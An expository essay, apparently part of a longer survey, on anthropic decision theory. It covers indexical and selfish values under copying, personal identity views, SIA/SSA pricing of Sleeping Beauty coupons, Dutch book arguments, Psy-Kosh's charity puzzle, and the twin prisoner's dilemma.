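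### Updateless theory and the word "I"

Dai (2023), in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, listed indexical values as the first open problem for updateless decision theory. Under this theory, agents evaluate whole histories of the world, and nothing in a history identifies which person in it is "me". Dai concluded that the theory only appears to solve the problem, because it assumes agents have no indexical values, whereas humans seem to have them.

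He has also explained that the theory is incompatible with indexical values but does not require an agent to value all of her copies equally. She may count the copy in Room 1 twice as much as the copy in Room 2, as long as she always uses the same weights, even after learning where she is. The theory therefore applies to a physically selfish Beauty whose aim is "the best for Beauty", but not to someone who wants the best for "me", whichever person that turns out to be.

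A reader of *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* denied that this was much of a problem. The reader argued that it is always sensible to commit in advance to caring about your copies, so anyone who doesn't is irrational. The reader compared such people to those who discount the future so steeply over short delays that they keep reversing their own plans. In the reader's view, both cases involve versions of one person who disagree about what matters, and a rational person should be able to negotiate a settlement among them.

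This is good advice for someone who knows she is about to be copied. It helps the chooser in the gift case less, because she already has the unit of pleasure and the other copy can offer her nothing. She can admit that she would once have been glad to bind herself, but still ask why she should act as though she had when she didn't.

Someone else proposed that an agent who isn't sure whether she is the original or a copy should follow the original's interests. She would then keep the unit if she was the original and give it away if she was the copy, and both of them could accept this rule before and after. The rule is still selfish in the everyday sense, because it favours one person over everyone else. Another reader doubted that "the original" was always well defined, and the proposer suggested falling back on whomever the original would have named as her successor. This doesn't help two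 people newly made by an incubator, because they have no original.

A third comment pointed out that non-indexical values are also unstable if an agent updates on what she sees. This is true in counterfactual mugging, where someone who wants only to raise money for a charity will refuse Omega, as an egoist does, if she ignores the heads world once she has seen tails. The copying gift is a better test of selfishness, because a fundraiser like her who updates would still choose the larger sum whichever copy she was.

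### Whom to care about after copying

The gift calculation assumed that an egoist cares equally about both of her future copies. Derek Parfit's work supports that assumption. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he argued that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, such as continuity of memory and character, and not any further fact about personal identity. In his best-known example, a machine scans and destroys your body, then sends the information to another planet, where a second machine builds an exact replica. Parfit thought you should care about the replica's future as much as you would have cared about your own.

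In *A Philosophical Metabolism Problem*, Labukt (2025) argues that you have no such reason to care about a replica. He thinks the example misleads people because you press the button voluntarily and because nobody is left behind. He replaces it with three offers from a truthful but unpleasant demon, who will build your replica on Mars whether you like it or not.

In the first case, the scan leaves you unharmed. You choose whether the demon makes you or your replica as happy as possible, and it makes the other as unhappy as possible. The options are morally equivalent, and you will forget the conversation. If Parfit is right, you might as well toss a coin. Labukt finds it hard to believe that you have no reason to choose the happy life for yourself.

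One reply comes from Robert Nozick, who thought you should care most about your "closest continuer". While you are alive, that is you, and you should care only somewhat about the replica. If you die, the replica becomes your closest continuer and deserves your full concern. The second offer challenges this view. This time, the scan will kill you in about a week. The demon plans to torture the replica for a day in two weeks, when it will be your closest continuer. If you let him torture you for a couple of hours now, he will torture the replica in two days instead, while you are still alive. The replica suffers equally either way. Nozick's view gives you a selfish reason to accept, but Labukt thinks accepting would be absurd.

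Nozick's view resembles the psychologically selfish objective, because on both your concern for one person depends on whether another exists. So Labukt's second offer also gives some reason to doubt that objective and the price of £1/2 that goes with it. The reason is indirect, because the demon's victim has a past that leads up to the replica, while Beauty and Snow White are two people who might have existed.

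The last offer concerns how much you still care selfishly about the replica. You choose whether the demon tortures the replica for a month, or you for a week and a stranger for the rest of the month. Labukt would let the replica suffer for the whole month, which suggests that he cares no more about it than about a stranger. He also allows for a weaker view, that replication reduces selfish concern by perhaps two thirds. Thirty days of the replica's suffering would then count as much as ten days of your own, so you should accept the week.

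These views lead to different answers in the copying case. Suppose that before the copying, the egoist gives her original body's pleasure a weight of 1 and the replica's a weight of *r*:

| Who will choose | Value if the chooser keeps | Value if the chooser gives | The egoist wants the gift if |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original | 1 | 2*r* | *r* is above 1/2 |
| The replica | *r* | 2 | *r* is below 2 |

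On Parfit's view *r* is 1, so the egoist wants the gift whoever chooses. On Labukt's weaker view *r* is 1/3. If the original chooses, the egoist wants her to keep the unit, and she does, so the earlier and later selves agree. But if the replica chooses, the egoist wants the gift even more than on Parfit's view, and the replica refuses. Labukt doesn't dispute that a replica has reason to look after itself, so his view removes the conflict only when the original chooses.

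Labukt extends the case against selfish concern for replicas to ordinary survival. He argues that if replacing all your matter at once undermines selfish concern, then replacing it molecule by molecule in a tenth of a second should too, and so should the slow turnover of matter in a living body. Your selfish reasons to care about your own future would then weaken within months and become negligible within years. He acknowledges that not everyone will share his intuitions. Peter Unger, for example, thinks replication destroys selfish concern but very fast gradual replacement leaves it intact. Labukt asks only that people treat his conclusion as a serious possibility.

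On either Parfit's view or Labukt's, a purely selfish objective makes more sense in the incubator problem than in the Sleeping Beauty problem, because Beauty on Monday shares almost all of her matter, memories and character with Beauty on Tuesday.

Even someone who cares equally about all her copies has to decide how to combine their welfare, such as by averaging it or adding it up. Dai asked whether a person who faced torture in an hour should make as many copies of herself as possible before then, none of whom would be tortured. If an egoist makes 999 copies and thinks of herself as equally likely to become any of the 1,000 people, she cuts her expected suffering by 99.9%. If she adds up the suffering instead, the copies make no difference, because one person will still be tortured for just as long.

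### One subject for every experience

Arnold Zuboff, whose unpublished examples led to the Sleeping Beauty problem, rejects the idea that there are separate selves to choose between. He calls his view universalism and sets it out most fully in his book *Finding Myself* (2025). He holds that all conscious experiences belong equally to one subject, so a stranger's pain is yours in the same way that your own is. He thinks each experience seems to be all you are undergoing only because the nervous systems that produce these experiences are not connected.

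One of Zuboff's arguments starts from a case like Labukt's, in which two unconscious people exchange the material of their bodies piece by piece, until each is made of what used to be the other. Zuboff argues that no stage of the exchange is the point where one person becomes the other. Labukt also found no sharp line in such cases, but he concluded that a person's selfish concern may barely extend to their own life next year, while Zuboff concludes that it should extend to everybody.

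Zuboff also argues for universalism from probability. On the ordinary view, you exist only because of a long and very unlikely series of biological events, whereas on his view you would have existed as long as anyone was conscious. He thinks universalism is more plausible because it makes your existence unsurprising. The argument assumes that "I exist" reports the existence of a particular person who might easily not have existed. The same reading of "I" gives a physically selfish Beauty her evidence for tails.

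If universalism is true, an egoist has the same aim as her copies and everyone else. In the gift case, she wants the two units to go to the other copy, both before and after the copying, because she will enjoy them whichever copy gets them. Learning that she is in Room 1 doesn't change her stake in the tails world, so it can't make her disagree with her earlier self there either. But universalism alone doesn't determine what she should pay for the original coupon. She should pay a total utilitarian's price if she adds up all the experiences that are hers, and an average utilitarian's price if she averages them.

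She might also accept Zuboff's view of whose experiences these are and still prefer the pleasure to occur in this body rather than the one next door. Zuboff would presumably call this a mistake, since he thinks people don't truly want things they want only because of a false belief. That reply works against a copy who wants the pleasure because she thinks it will otherwise be somebody else's, but not against one who simply cares about a particular body. Her aim is fixed and can be stated without the word "I", and she can act on it consistently whether or not universalism is true.

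## Beliefs about location and counting the copies twice

Most of the prices given so far for common-aim agents came from plans, which need only the ordinary odds of the coin. Someone who wakes during the experiment will more naturally ask how likely tails is and what she would gain by buying. To answer, she needs a rule for belief, such as SIA or SSA, and a rule for choice, which is either causal decision theory, where she counts only her own purchase, or evidential decision theory, where she also counts the linked purchases. With some combinations of these rules, she loses money that she would have kept by following the plan.

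### A price for every combination

Suppose Beauty is a total utilitarian who follows SIA, so she gives tails a probability of 2/3. If she counts only her own purchase, buying is worth

2/3 × (1 − *x*) − 1/3 × *x* = 2/3 − *x*,

and she breaks even at £2/3. If she also counts the linked purchase, her gain on tails doubles. Buying is then worth

2/3 × 2(1 − *x*) − 1/3 × *x* = 4/3 − 5*x*/3,

and she breaks even at £4/5. Under SSA, with tails at 1/2, the same two calculations give 1/2 − *x* and 1 − 3*x*/2, so the prices are £1/2 and £2/3.

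An averager's own purchase raises the average on tails by (1 − *x*)/2, because the average is over two people. If she counts both purchases, the average rises by 1 − *x*. A selfish copy gains 1 − *x* on tails whether she counts one purchase or both, because the other copy's purchase is worth nothing to her.

| Objective | SIA, own purchase | SIA, linked purchases | SSA, own purchase | SSA, linked purchases |
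|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarian | £2/3 | £4/5 | £1/2 | £2/3 |
| Averager over the copies | £1/2 | £2/3 | £1/3 | £1/2 |
| Selfish | £2/3 | £2/3 | £1/2 | £1/2 |

Every price in the table satisfies

*x*/(1 − *x*) = (odds of tails) × (weight of the tails gain).

The odds of tails are 2 under SIA and 1 under SSA. The weight is the number of times the buyer counts the gain of 1 − *x* when the coin falls tails. For a total utilitarian, the weight is 1 if she counts only her own purchase and 2 if she counts both. For an averager, it is 1/2 or 1, respectively. A total utilitarian who uses SIA and counts both purchases multiplies 2 × 2 to get 4, which gives the price of £4/5. An averager who uses SSA and counts only her own purchase multiplies 1 × 1/2 to get 1/2, which gives £1/3.

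The advance policy is to pay up to £2/3 for a total utilitarian and up to £1/2 for an averager. In both rows, two combinations match it: SIA with one's own purchase, and SSA with linked purchases. SIA accounts for the second tails copy by making tails more probable, and counting linked purchases accounts for her by making tails more valuable. Either adjustment is enough on its own, so an agent who makes both pays too much and one who makes neither pays too little. With *n* copies on tails, a total utilitarian who makes both adjustments will pay up to *n*²/(*n*² + 1) pounds. For nine copies that is almost 99p, compared with 90p under the advance policy.

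Armstrong concludes that nobody can work out Beauty's probabilities or decision theory from her bets alone, because different combinations of the two lead to the same bets. For selfish copies, SIA gives the physically selfish price and SSA gives the psychologically selfish one.

### Paying 75p

Suppose the coupon costs 75p, and Beauty is a total utilitarian who follows SIA and counts linked purchases. On waking, she expects buying to bring 2/3 × 50p − 1/3 × 75p, a gain of about 8p. Judged before the toss, the same rule brings

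1/2 × (−75p) + 1/2 × 2 × 25p = −12.5p.

In a hundred tosses that split evenly, she loses £37.50 on heads and makes £25 on tails, so she ends £12.50 down. But she wakes 150 times and each time expects to gain a twelfth of a pound, which adds up to a gain of £12.50. The two totals differ by £25 because the copies make 50p between them after each of the 50 tails tosses, and the Monday copy and the Tuesday copy each credit the whole 50p to their own decision.

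The gnomes in *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents* make the same mistake in a different form. A gnome who shares a total utilitarian's aim could be in four equally likely situations. If people buy at 75p, the results are −75p, −75p, 50p and 50p, which average −12.5p. One of the two losses happens when the gnome's own cell is empty and the only buyer is in the other cell. Once a person appears in its cell, the gnome drops that situation, and the remaining three average a gain of about 8p. For Sleeping Beauty, the neglected situation is Tuesday after heads, when she is asleep but Monday's purchase has still lost money.

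One commenter on that post did not think the gnome had simply miscalculated, since buying at 75 cents does have the better expected result given that there is a person in the cell. To reject the purchase, the gnome has to take account of a situation it knows it isn't in. The commenter's best argument for doing so was that an agent who ignores such situations permits everyone whose decisions are linked to hers to ignore them too, which she would not want. The commenter admitted that this was harder to justify than the arithmetic.

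Armstrong raised a further difficulty in the same discussion, about an ordinary total utilitarian and an agent who cares about everybody, but only in worlds where she herself exists. The two agree about the value of every world that either could find herself in, so he saw no reason to give them different prices. But they disagree about a world that contains only the other person. An agent planning in advance takes that world into account, and £4/5 is the correct price for someone who is indifferent to it.

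### One decider or nine

Psy-Kosh's puzzle leads to the same mistake without any copying or amnesia. The version in *Solve Psy-kosh's non-anthropic problem* has the same set-up as the earlier puzzle about ten people, in which one person is a "decider" if a coin lands heads, nine are if it lands tails, and each learns only whether she is a decider. Here, though, all ten want to raise money for children in Africa. If the deciders all say "nay", the organiser gives $700 to charity whichever way the coin landed. If they all say "yea", he gives $100 on heads and $1,000 on tails. If they disagree, he gives nothing.

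If the ten people agree on a rule beforehand, "yea" is worth 1/2 × 100 + 1/2 × 1,000 = $550 and "nay" is worth $700, so they should choose "nay". When one of them learns that she is a decider, she raises her probability of tails to 90%, because she was nine times as likely to be a decider after tails as after heads. "Yea" then seems to be worth 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 1,000 = $910.

The decider's 90% probability for tails is hard to fault. All ten people exist whichever way the coin falls, and a follower of SSA who puts all ten in her reference class gets the same figure as a follower of SIA. The mistake must therefore come from combining that probability with the full $1,000. The decider ignores what the rule does when she isn't asked. In that case heads has a probability of 90%, and a "yea" from the others is worth only 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 1,000 = $190. She has an even chance of being a decider,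 so the rule's expected value is the average of $910 and $190, which is $550.

Readers of the post proposed several repairs:

- One was to divide the credit. On tails, a decider is one of nine people responsible for the donation, so she should claim a ninth of it. "Yea" is then worth 0.9 × 1,000/9 + 0.1 × 100 = $110, and "nay" is worth 0.9 × 700/9 + 0.1 × 700 = $140.
- Another was to treat the deciders as a single body. That body always knew it would exist and would receive the question, so it learns nothing about the coin, and "yea" is still worth $550.

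Both repairs leave "yea" and "nay" in the ratio of 550 to 700. Dividing the credit also gives the right price for the single coupon that Beauty's copies buy together. Under SIA, a tails copy who takes half the credit for the coupon pays up to £1/2, as the plan requires, but one who takes all the credit pays up to £2/3.

Counting only one's own answer works less well here than it did for separate coupons. If a decider expects the others to say "nay", her own "yea" earns $100 on heads and nothing on tails, an average of $10, compared with $700 for "nay", so she keeps to the plan. But if she expects the others to say "yea", then "yea" is worth $910 and "nay" 0.1 × 700 = $70. Like the two taxis that both toss coins, ten people who all expect "yea" have no reason to change alone, although they would do better to change together.

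The answer reverses when the organiser pays each decider separately and the deciders keep the money. Before the toss, a person's expected payoff is $455 from "yea" and $350 from "nay". After she learns that she is a decider, the figures are $910 and $700. The $910 was the wrong figure for a charitable decider to use, but it is right for a selfish one. Both figures exactly double because she had only an even chance of being asked, so the news gives her no reason to change her mind.

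The charitable objective counts the tails payout once, while the selfish objective counts it nine times. A "yea" on tails brings the charity $1,000 however many people said it, but it brings $1,000 to each of nine selfish people, so before the toss any one of them is nine times as likely to collect on tails as on heads. Generosity by itself does not change the answer, because if the organiser gave the charity a separate donation for every decider, "yea" would be worth 1/2 × 100 + 1/2 × 9,000 = $4,550 and "nay" 1/2 × 700 + 1/2 × 6,300 = $3,500, and the charitable group should also say "yea".

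### Bets that always lose

A Dutch book is a set of bets that someone would accept one at a time, but that together lose her money whatever happens. Philosophers have long used Dutch books to show that a set of beliefs is unreasonable. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, sets out one that Christopher Hitchcock published in 2004 against halfers. He also cites a 2010 paper by Rachael Briggs, whose own Dutch book catches some thirders. Each has one bet on Sunday and another at every waking. (The bookmaker can add a few pence to each bet to make sure that Beauty accepts.)

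| | Hitchcock, heads | Hitchcock, tails | Briggs, heads | Briggs, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday | −15 | +15 | +15 | −15 |
| Each waking | +10 | −10 | −20 | +5 |
| Whole experiment | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 |

Accepting Hitchcock's waking bet means selling twenty of the coupons at 50p each, and accepting Briggs's means buying twenty-five at 80p each. A halfer who follows causal decision theory values a coupon at 50p, so she will sell at that price, while a thirder who follows evidential decision theory values it at 80p, so she will buy. If the copies pool their money, a coupon is worth £2/3 to Beauty, and each bookmaker profits from the difference.

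The other two combinations give £2/3, so they refuse both bets. Kai Draper and Joel Pust made this reply to Hitchcock on behalf of halfers, using an earlier observation by Frank Arntzenius. An evidential halfer expects to lose the waking bet twice on tails, so she values the bet at 1/2 × 10 − 1/2 × 20 = −5. Draper and Pust also suggested a Dutch book that would work against some evidential halfers, in which the bookmaker tells Beauty that it is Monday before offering the second bet. Under SSA her probability of heads rises to 2/3, so she will accept a bet that wins 10 on heads and loses 20 on tails. Together with Hitchcock's Sunday bet, this loses her 5 whether the coin lands heads or tails. The Dutch book fails against "double halfers", whose probability of heads stays at 1/2 even when they know the day.

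Briggs proved that causal thirders and evidential halfers are both safe in a wide range of cases. Suppose Beauty wakes *N* times in a given world and each waking bet pays *X* there. An evidential halfer multiplies the payoff by *N*, because she expects to accept every time. A causal thirder leaves the payoff alone but multiplies the world's probability by *N*. Both accept if the sum over worlds of

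(ordinary probability of the world) × *N* × *X*

is positive. Conitzer notes that Wolfgang Schwarz found the same pairing of beliefs and decision theories in the problem of the absentminded driver.

A bookmaker who knows more than Beauty can exploit almost anyone, so these arguments need a fair bookmaker. In Hitchcock's example of an unfair one, a thirder pays 15 on Sunday for a bet that returns 30 on heads, and 20 on Monday for a bet that returns 30 on tails. She loses 5 whichever way the coin falls, but only because the bookmaker knows not to offer the second bet again on Tuesday. If Beauty realised this, she could infer from the offer that it was Monday. A fair bookmaker could sleep beside her during the experiment and take the same drug, and she would still accept his bets if he told her his whole strategy in advance.

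Zhang (2026), in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, uses the evidential reply to defend the halfers, arguing that causal decision theory is the wrong theory for Sleeping Beauty. Causal decision theory is usually applied to cases where the relevant facts are already settled, but on Monday Beauty has not yet decided what to do on Tuesday. A causal halfer who knew about Hitchcock's bets in advance would see that she would lose, and could refuse to take part. If tails led to a hundred wakings, she would lose far more by accepting each time, whereas an evidential halfer would decline however many there were. Zhang concludes that evidential theory suits the problem better, and therefore that the probability of heads is 1/2.

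The last step is doubtful, because these are mostly objections to causal *halfers*. A causal thirder values Hitchcock's waking bet at 1/3 × 10 − 2/3 × 10, an expected loss of more than 3, and she values it even lower with a hundred wakings. Zhang's first objection does apply to her, but it is evidence only that causal theory is unusual in this setting, not that it leads her to make bad decisions. Evidential halfers also face a problem.

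### White, black and grey rooms

Briggs's proof assumes that Beauty has the same information at every waking. Conitzer found that if she doesn't, she can lose money by following evidential decision theory, whether she is a halfer or a thirder. In his example, Beauty always wakes on Monday and again on Tuesday, with no memory of Monday. One coin decides whether Monday's room is white or black. A second coin decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour.

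When Beauty wakes in a white room, three of the four equally likely combinations of tosses remain, and each of the three includes exactly one waking in a white room. Halfers and thirders agree that each has a probability of 1/3. In two of the three the second coin came up "opposite", so "opposite" has a probability of 2/3. The bookmaker offers one bet on Sunday and another whenever she wakes in a white or black room:

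| | Second coin says grey | Second coin says opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday bet | +22 | −20 |
| Bet in each white or black room | −24 | +9 |
| Number of white or black rooms | 1 | 2 |
| Whole experiment | −2 | −2 |

Beauty should accept the Sunday bet, which is worth 1 on average. In the white room, a causal decision theorist values the second bet at 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −2 and refuses. An evidential decision theorist reasons that her choice doesn't depend on the colour, so if she accepts in the white room, she would also accept in the black room. She values the bet at 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4 and accepts, although the policy of accepting was worth 1/2 × 18 − 1/2 × 24 = −3 before the tosses.

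Conitzer explains this from the point of view of a causal thirder, who thinks that evidential decision theorists and halfers make different mistakes. The evidential mistake is to count the payoff again for every *similar* waking. The halfer's mistake is to ignore the number of *indistinguishable* wakings in a world when assigning probabilities. In the original problem, all the similar wakings are also indistinguishable, so the two mistakes cancel. Wakings in white and black rooms are similar but easy to tell apart, so the halfer's probabilities are the same as everyone else's and no longer cancel the repeated payoff.

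An evidential decision theorist could insist that her choice in a white room is no evidence of what she would do in a black one. Conitzer finds this hard to believe. If we see Kim treat someone on her left kindly, we don't conclude that she is kind only to people on her left. He adds that the example could include a brain scan showing that the colour of the room has no effect on Beauty's decisions.

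A halfer might try to avoid this problem by choosing her reference class carefully. If it contains only wakings in white and black rooms, a random member is certain to be in a white or black room whether the second coin comes up "grey" or "opposite". The probability of "opposite" is then 1/2, the bet is worth −3, and she refuses it. Conitzer considered such a class and objected that nobody would leave out the grey room except because of the bets, and that the probability of a coin toss shouldn't depend on which bets are offered. An agent who follows her advance policy doesn't need this class, because she calculates the −3 directly from the policy.

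### Whose money is it?

These Dutch books add together Beauty's wins and losses at different wakings, and Armstrong's objection about the copies' concern for one another applies to that step. They also depend on his consistency principle, because without it the person who bets on Sunday and the person who bets on waking need not count each other's losses as their own.

Conitzer makes the assumption explicit in a version without amnesia, in which two women, White and Black, take Beauty's place. White wakes whenever Beauty would have woken in a white room, and Black wakes whenever Beauty would have woken in a black one. They bet from a joint account, which both want to be as large as possible, and the same bets reduce it by 2. He concedes that a sure loss for two people is weaker evidence of irrationality than a sure loss for one, since rational people with different preferences can end up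 with a result they all dislike. But White and Black have the same preferences, so he thinks the argument still has force.

Suppose the copies have no joint account. Beauty places her Sunday bet, the coin lands, and the bookmaker settles up. On tails, a machine then duplicates her, wallet included, and each copy keeps whatever she wins from then on. With Hitchcock's bets, a heads copy ends 5 down, as before, but each tails copy inherits a gain of 15 and loses 10, so she ends 5 up. The bets are now an even gamble, which an averager or a selfish copy who gives tails a probability of 1/2 can accept without facing a sure loss.

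A different pair of bets now guarantees a loss. On Sunday, Beauty takes a bet that wins 15 on heads and loses 15 on tails. At each waking, she is offered a bet that loses 20 on heads and wins 10 on tails, which is equivalent to buying thirty coupons at £2/3 each. An averager who follows SIA and counts linked purchases values the waking bet at 2/3 × 10 − 1/3 × 20 = 0, so she will accept it if offered a few pence more. A selfish follower of SIA also accepts, whether or not she counts linked purchases. On heads the buyer ends at 15 − 20 = −5, and on tails each copy ends at −15 + 10 = −5. If the copies pooled their money, the tails result would be −15 + 20 = 5 and there would be no Dutch book.

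Hitchcock's argument against causal halfers depends on the copies pooling their money. If each copy keeps her own money, a similar argument applies to followers of the self-indication assumption (SIA). Selfish followers can defend their loss, because what Beauty wanted when she bet on Sunday is not exactly what each copy wants now. A follower who cares about the copies' average winnings has the same aim as Beauty had on Sunday, so she lacks this defence. She can avoid the loss by counting only her own purchase or by switching to the self-sampling assumption (SSA).

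### Accepting the loss

Some philosophers would rather keep both SIA and evidential decision theory and take the bets. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, a forum post from 2024, argues that an agent who does so is not making a mistake. ("EDT" is evidential decision theory, and "anthropically updating" means changing one's probabilities because of one's own place in the world, as followers of SIA do.)

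According to the post, if Beauty can commit herself on Sunday, she will see that Briggs's two bets together lose her money and bind herself to refuse the second, as evidential decision theory recommends. If she has made no commitment, then on waking she thinks tails is likely and knows that her choice is correlated with the other copy's, and both considerations favour taking the bet. The post finds no reason for her to decide as though it were still Sunday and heads were as likely as it was then.

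This position is consistent, but a total utilitarian who holds it would pay up to 12.5p on Sunday to stop herself from later buying coupons at 75p each. If an ordinary resolution is enough to bind her, as Armstrong thinks, she has little excuse for not making one. The defence is more plausible for people created in an incubator, who had no earlier chance to commit. Dai pointed out in the comments that agents who foresee such choices will make themselves updateless, so in the long run almost nobody would still be updating. He found it strange that a correct way of reasoning would be so rare. The post's author replied that those agents would refuse to update because their predecessors had bound them, and that he had no such predecessor.

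The post also discusses the double-counting objection through an example from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. A calculator that is right 99% of the time reports that a mathematical statement is true, and you had thought it equally likely to be true or false. Christiano thinks you should clearly bet at 99%, and that 99.9% would be a very bad bet. Suppose that a hundred copies of you each consult such a calculator. If the statement is true, about 99 of them see "true", and if it is false, about one does. Seeing "true" therefore makes the odds 99 to 1 that the statement is true. If you then also credit yourself with the bets of every copy who saw the same thing, you multiply by 99 again and will accept odds of up to 9,801 to 1. You would then accept a bet at 99.9%, which risks £999 to win £1. The copies would together win £99 if the statement was true and lose £999 if it was false, an average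 loss of £450.

The post replies that this objection applies only to people who care about their copies' winnings, because a selfish person has nothing to count twice. If double counting were a reason to give up SIA, someone who came to care more about her copies would have to change her belief about the coin. The post calls this a bizarre way to form beliefs. The argument shows only that SIA need not be at fault, since an agent could keep her belief and change how she counts the winnings.

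Evidential decision theorists who want to follow the best advance policy usually adopt a narrow form of SSA. The reference class contains only observers with exactly the agent's own evidence. She rules out worlds that contain no such observer, and otherwise leaves the odds as they were. Caspar Oesterheld and Conitzer showed in 2024, in work on agents with imperfect recall, that this combination is optimal by the standard of the advance plan. They also found a Dutch book against evidential theorists who use SSA with a wide class. (Psy-Kosh's charity is a case where such agents go wrong. With all ten people in the class, SSA gives 90% for tails, and the decider says "yea".)

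On the post's reading, the proof requires that other agents act as you do exactly when they have the same evidence as you, and that you care about their payoffs as much as your own. Conitzer's coloured rooms break the first condition, since Beauty acts the same way on different evidence. The post's author suggests that this condition can also fail when people with the same evidence don't reliably act alike.

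In his example, ten people close their eyes in a room. God puts a red jacket on one of them at random if a coin lands heads, and on all ten if it lands tails. Each person can then see only her own jacket, and God offers a deal to everyone wearing a red one. Suppose the deal pays £5 on heads and costs £1 on tails. Under the narrow form of SSA, a person who sees her red jacket keeps heads at 1/2, because somebody was going to wear one either way. If she treats the others' choices as independent of hers and counts only her own result, the deal is worth 1/2 × 5 − 1/2 × 1 = £2. But if everyone in a red jacket accepts, the group wins £5 on heads and loses £10 on tails, an average loss of £2.50. Her calculation leaves the nine extra people on tails out of the probabilities, because she keeps heads at 1/2, and also out of the stakes, because she treats their choices as independent.

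## Copies that partly share aims or differ from one another

So far, copies have mostly counted each other's winnings either in full or not at all. But someone could care about her copy and still care more about herself. Suppose each copy values a pound for the other as much as a fraction *a* of a pound for herself. If *a* is 0, she is selfish, and if *a* is 1, she is a total utilitarian as far as the copies are concerned.

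The effect on the price of the coupon depends on which kind of selfishness she starts from. A psychologically selfish Beauty already cares fully about whoever is alone on heads, so buying costs her *x* there. On tails she gains 1 − *x* and values the other copy's equal gain at *a*(1 − *x*). Buying is worth

1/2 × (−*x*) + 1/2 × (1 + *a*)(1 − *x*),

and her break-even price is (1 + *a*)/(2 + *a*), which rises from £1/2 to £2/3 as *a* goes from 0 to 1.

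A physically selfish Beauty starts with no interest in a world that contains only Snow White. Once she has some concern for Snow White, she minds a little if Snow White loses money there. Buying is then worth

1/4 × (−*x*) + 1/4 × (−*ax*) + 1/2 × (1 + *a*)(1 − *x*) = (1 + *a*)(1/2 − 3*x*/4),

which reaches zero at £2/3 for every *a* above −1.

| Concern *a* | Price from the psychological start | Value of buying at 60p | Price from the physical start | Value of buying at 60p |
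|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1/2 | £1/3 | −20p | £2/3 | 2.5p |
| 0 | £1/2 | −10p | £2/3 | 5p |
| 1/2 | £3/5 | 0 | £2/3 | 7.5p |
| 1 | £2/3 | 10p | £2/3 | 10p |

Caring about Snow White raises the stakes for Beauty without changing her decision, because the two have the same prospects. Each has a 1/4 chance of losing *x* and a 1/2 chance of gaining 1 − *x*, so a good bet for one is a good bet for the other. This holds only if Beauty also cares about Snow White in the world where Snow White exists without her. If she doesn't, the price is 2(1 + *a*)/(3 + 2*a*), which rises from £2/3 to £4/5 as *a* goes from 0 to 1.

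When there are many copies, even slight concern for the others can greatly raise the price an agent will pay. If tails creates *n* people, the psychologically selfish price becomes (1 + (*n* − 1)*a*)/(2 + (*n* − 1)*a*). With a thousand copies, someone who values another copy's pound at only a penny will pay almost 92p, compared with 50p if she is entirely selfish. The physically selfish price stays at *n*/(*n* + 1), whatever *a* is.

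An agent might also mix whole objectives, and Armstrong points out that their scale then matters. An equal mix of average and total utilitarianism gives a price of £3/5, while an equal mix of average utilitarianism and physical selfishness gives £4/7. Total utilitarianism moves the price closer to £2/3 because its expected values are twice those of physical selfishness.

### A dilemma between copies

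The coupon never asks a copy to give something up for another. The prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle in game theory, does. Two copies in separate rooms each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and receive these payoffs:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 each | 0 for you, 5 for the other |
| You defect | 5 for you, 0 for the other | 1 each |

Selfish copies who treat their choices as linked cooperate, because each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A selfish copy who follows causal decision theory takes the other's choice as given. Defecting then gets her 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of nothing if the other defects. Both copies therefore defect and get 1 each.

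Total utilitarians cooperate even without the link, because cooperating raises the total from 5 to 6 if the other cooperates and from 2 to 5 if the other defects. The link matters to a selfish prisoner because she gains more from the other's cooperation than from her own defection. In the coupon bet, by contrast, the link affected the total utilitarian's price but not the selfish copy's.

A causal reasoner who gives the other copy's payoff a weight of *a* relative to her own will cooperate with a cooperator if 3 + 3*a* is more than 5, which means *a* is above 2/3. She will cooperate with a defector if 5*a* is more than 1 + *a*, which means *a* is above 1/4. Between these values she wants to do the opposite of what the other copy does, which identical copies can't arrange. When *a* is 1/2, the only shared rule that neither copy would want to depart from alone is to cooperate with probability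 2/3, and each then earns about 2.56 on average. Copies who take the link between their choices into account compare 3(1 + *a*) for both cooperating with 1 + *a* for both defecting, so they cooperate and earn 3 each for any *a* above −1.

### Superrationality and the causal reply

The best-known argument for cooperating comes from a 1983 magazine column that Hofstadter (1985) reprinted in *Metamagical Themas*. He sent a letter to twenty friends, asking each to choose C (cooperate) or D (defect) without consulting anyone. Each player's choice would be matched against those of the other nineteen, with the payoffs above in dollars. He told them to aim only to make as much money as possible. Each would get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected.

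Hofstadter argued that if there is a rational answer, it is the same for everyone in the same position. Rational players will therefore either all choose C and get $57 each, or all choose D and get $19 each. Each of them prefers $57, so C is the rational choice. He called players "superrational" if they reason this way and rely on the others to do so too. He knew this might sound like voodoo, as if one player's choice could influence another's. He replied that two schoolchildren on opposite sides of the country will both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13, even though neither affects the other.

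Fourteen of Hofstadter's friends defected and six cooperated, which earned the defectors $43 each and the cooperators $15 each. One defector, Sidney Nagel, had lost sleep over the decision. He wanted to cooperate but couldn't justify it, since nothing he did would affect anyone else's choice. Some cooperated for what Hofstadter considered the wrong reasons. Charles Brenner, for example, didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector.

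Hofstadter's argument requires that his friends reason alike, and the split suggests that they did not. Copies of one agent do reason alike, so the remaining dispute is whether a selfish agent should count the link between their choices as a reason to cooperate. Joyce (2016), in *Causal decision theory*, says that many people will find the twin dilemma easy, though they may disagree about the answer.

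Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, defended defection. In his version, each player can take $1,000, and each receives $1 million if the other player doesn't take theirs. He argued that this is the same as Newcomb's problem, in which you receive the million if a predictor expects you to leave the $1,000. A good way to predict what someone will do is to put a replica of her in the same situation, and the other player is a replica of sorts. Lewis thought it rational to take the $1,000 however alike the players are and however certain they are of choosing alike. He reasoned that whether you get the million doesn't depend on what you do, so taking the $1,000 always leaves you $1,000 better off.

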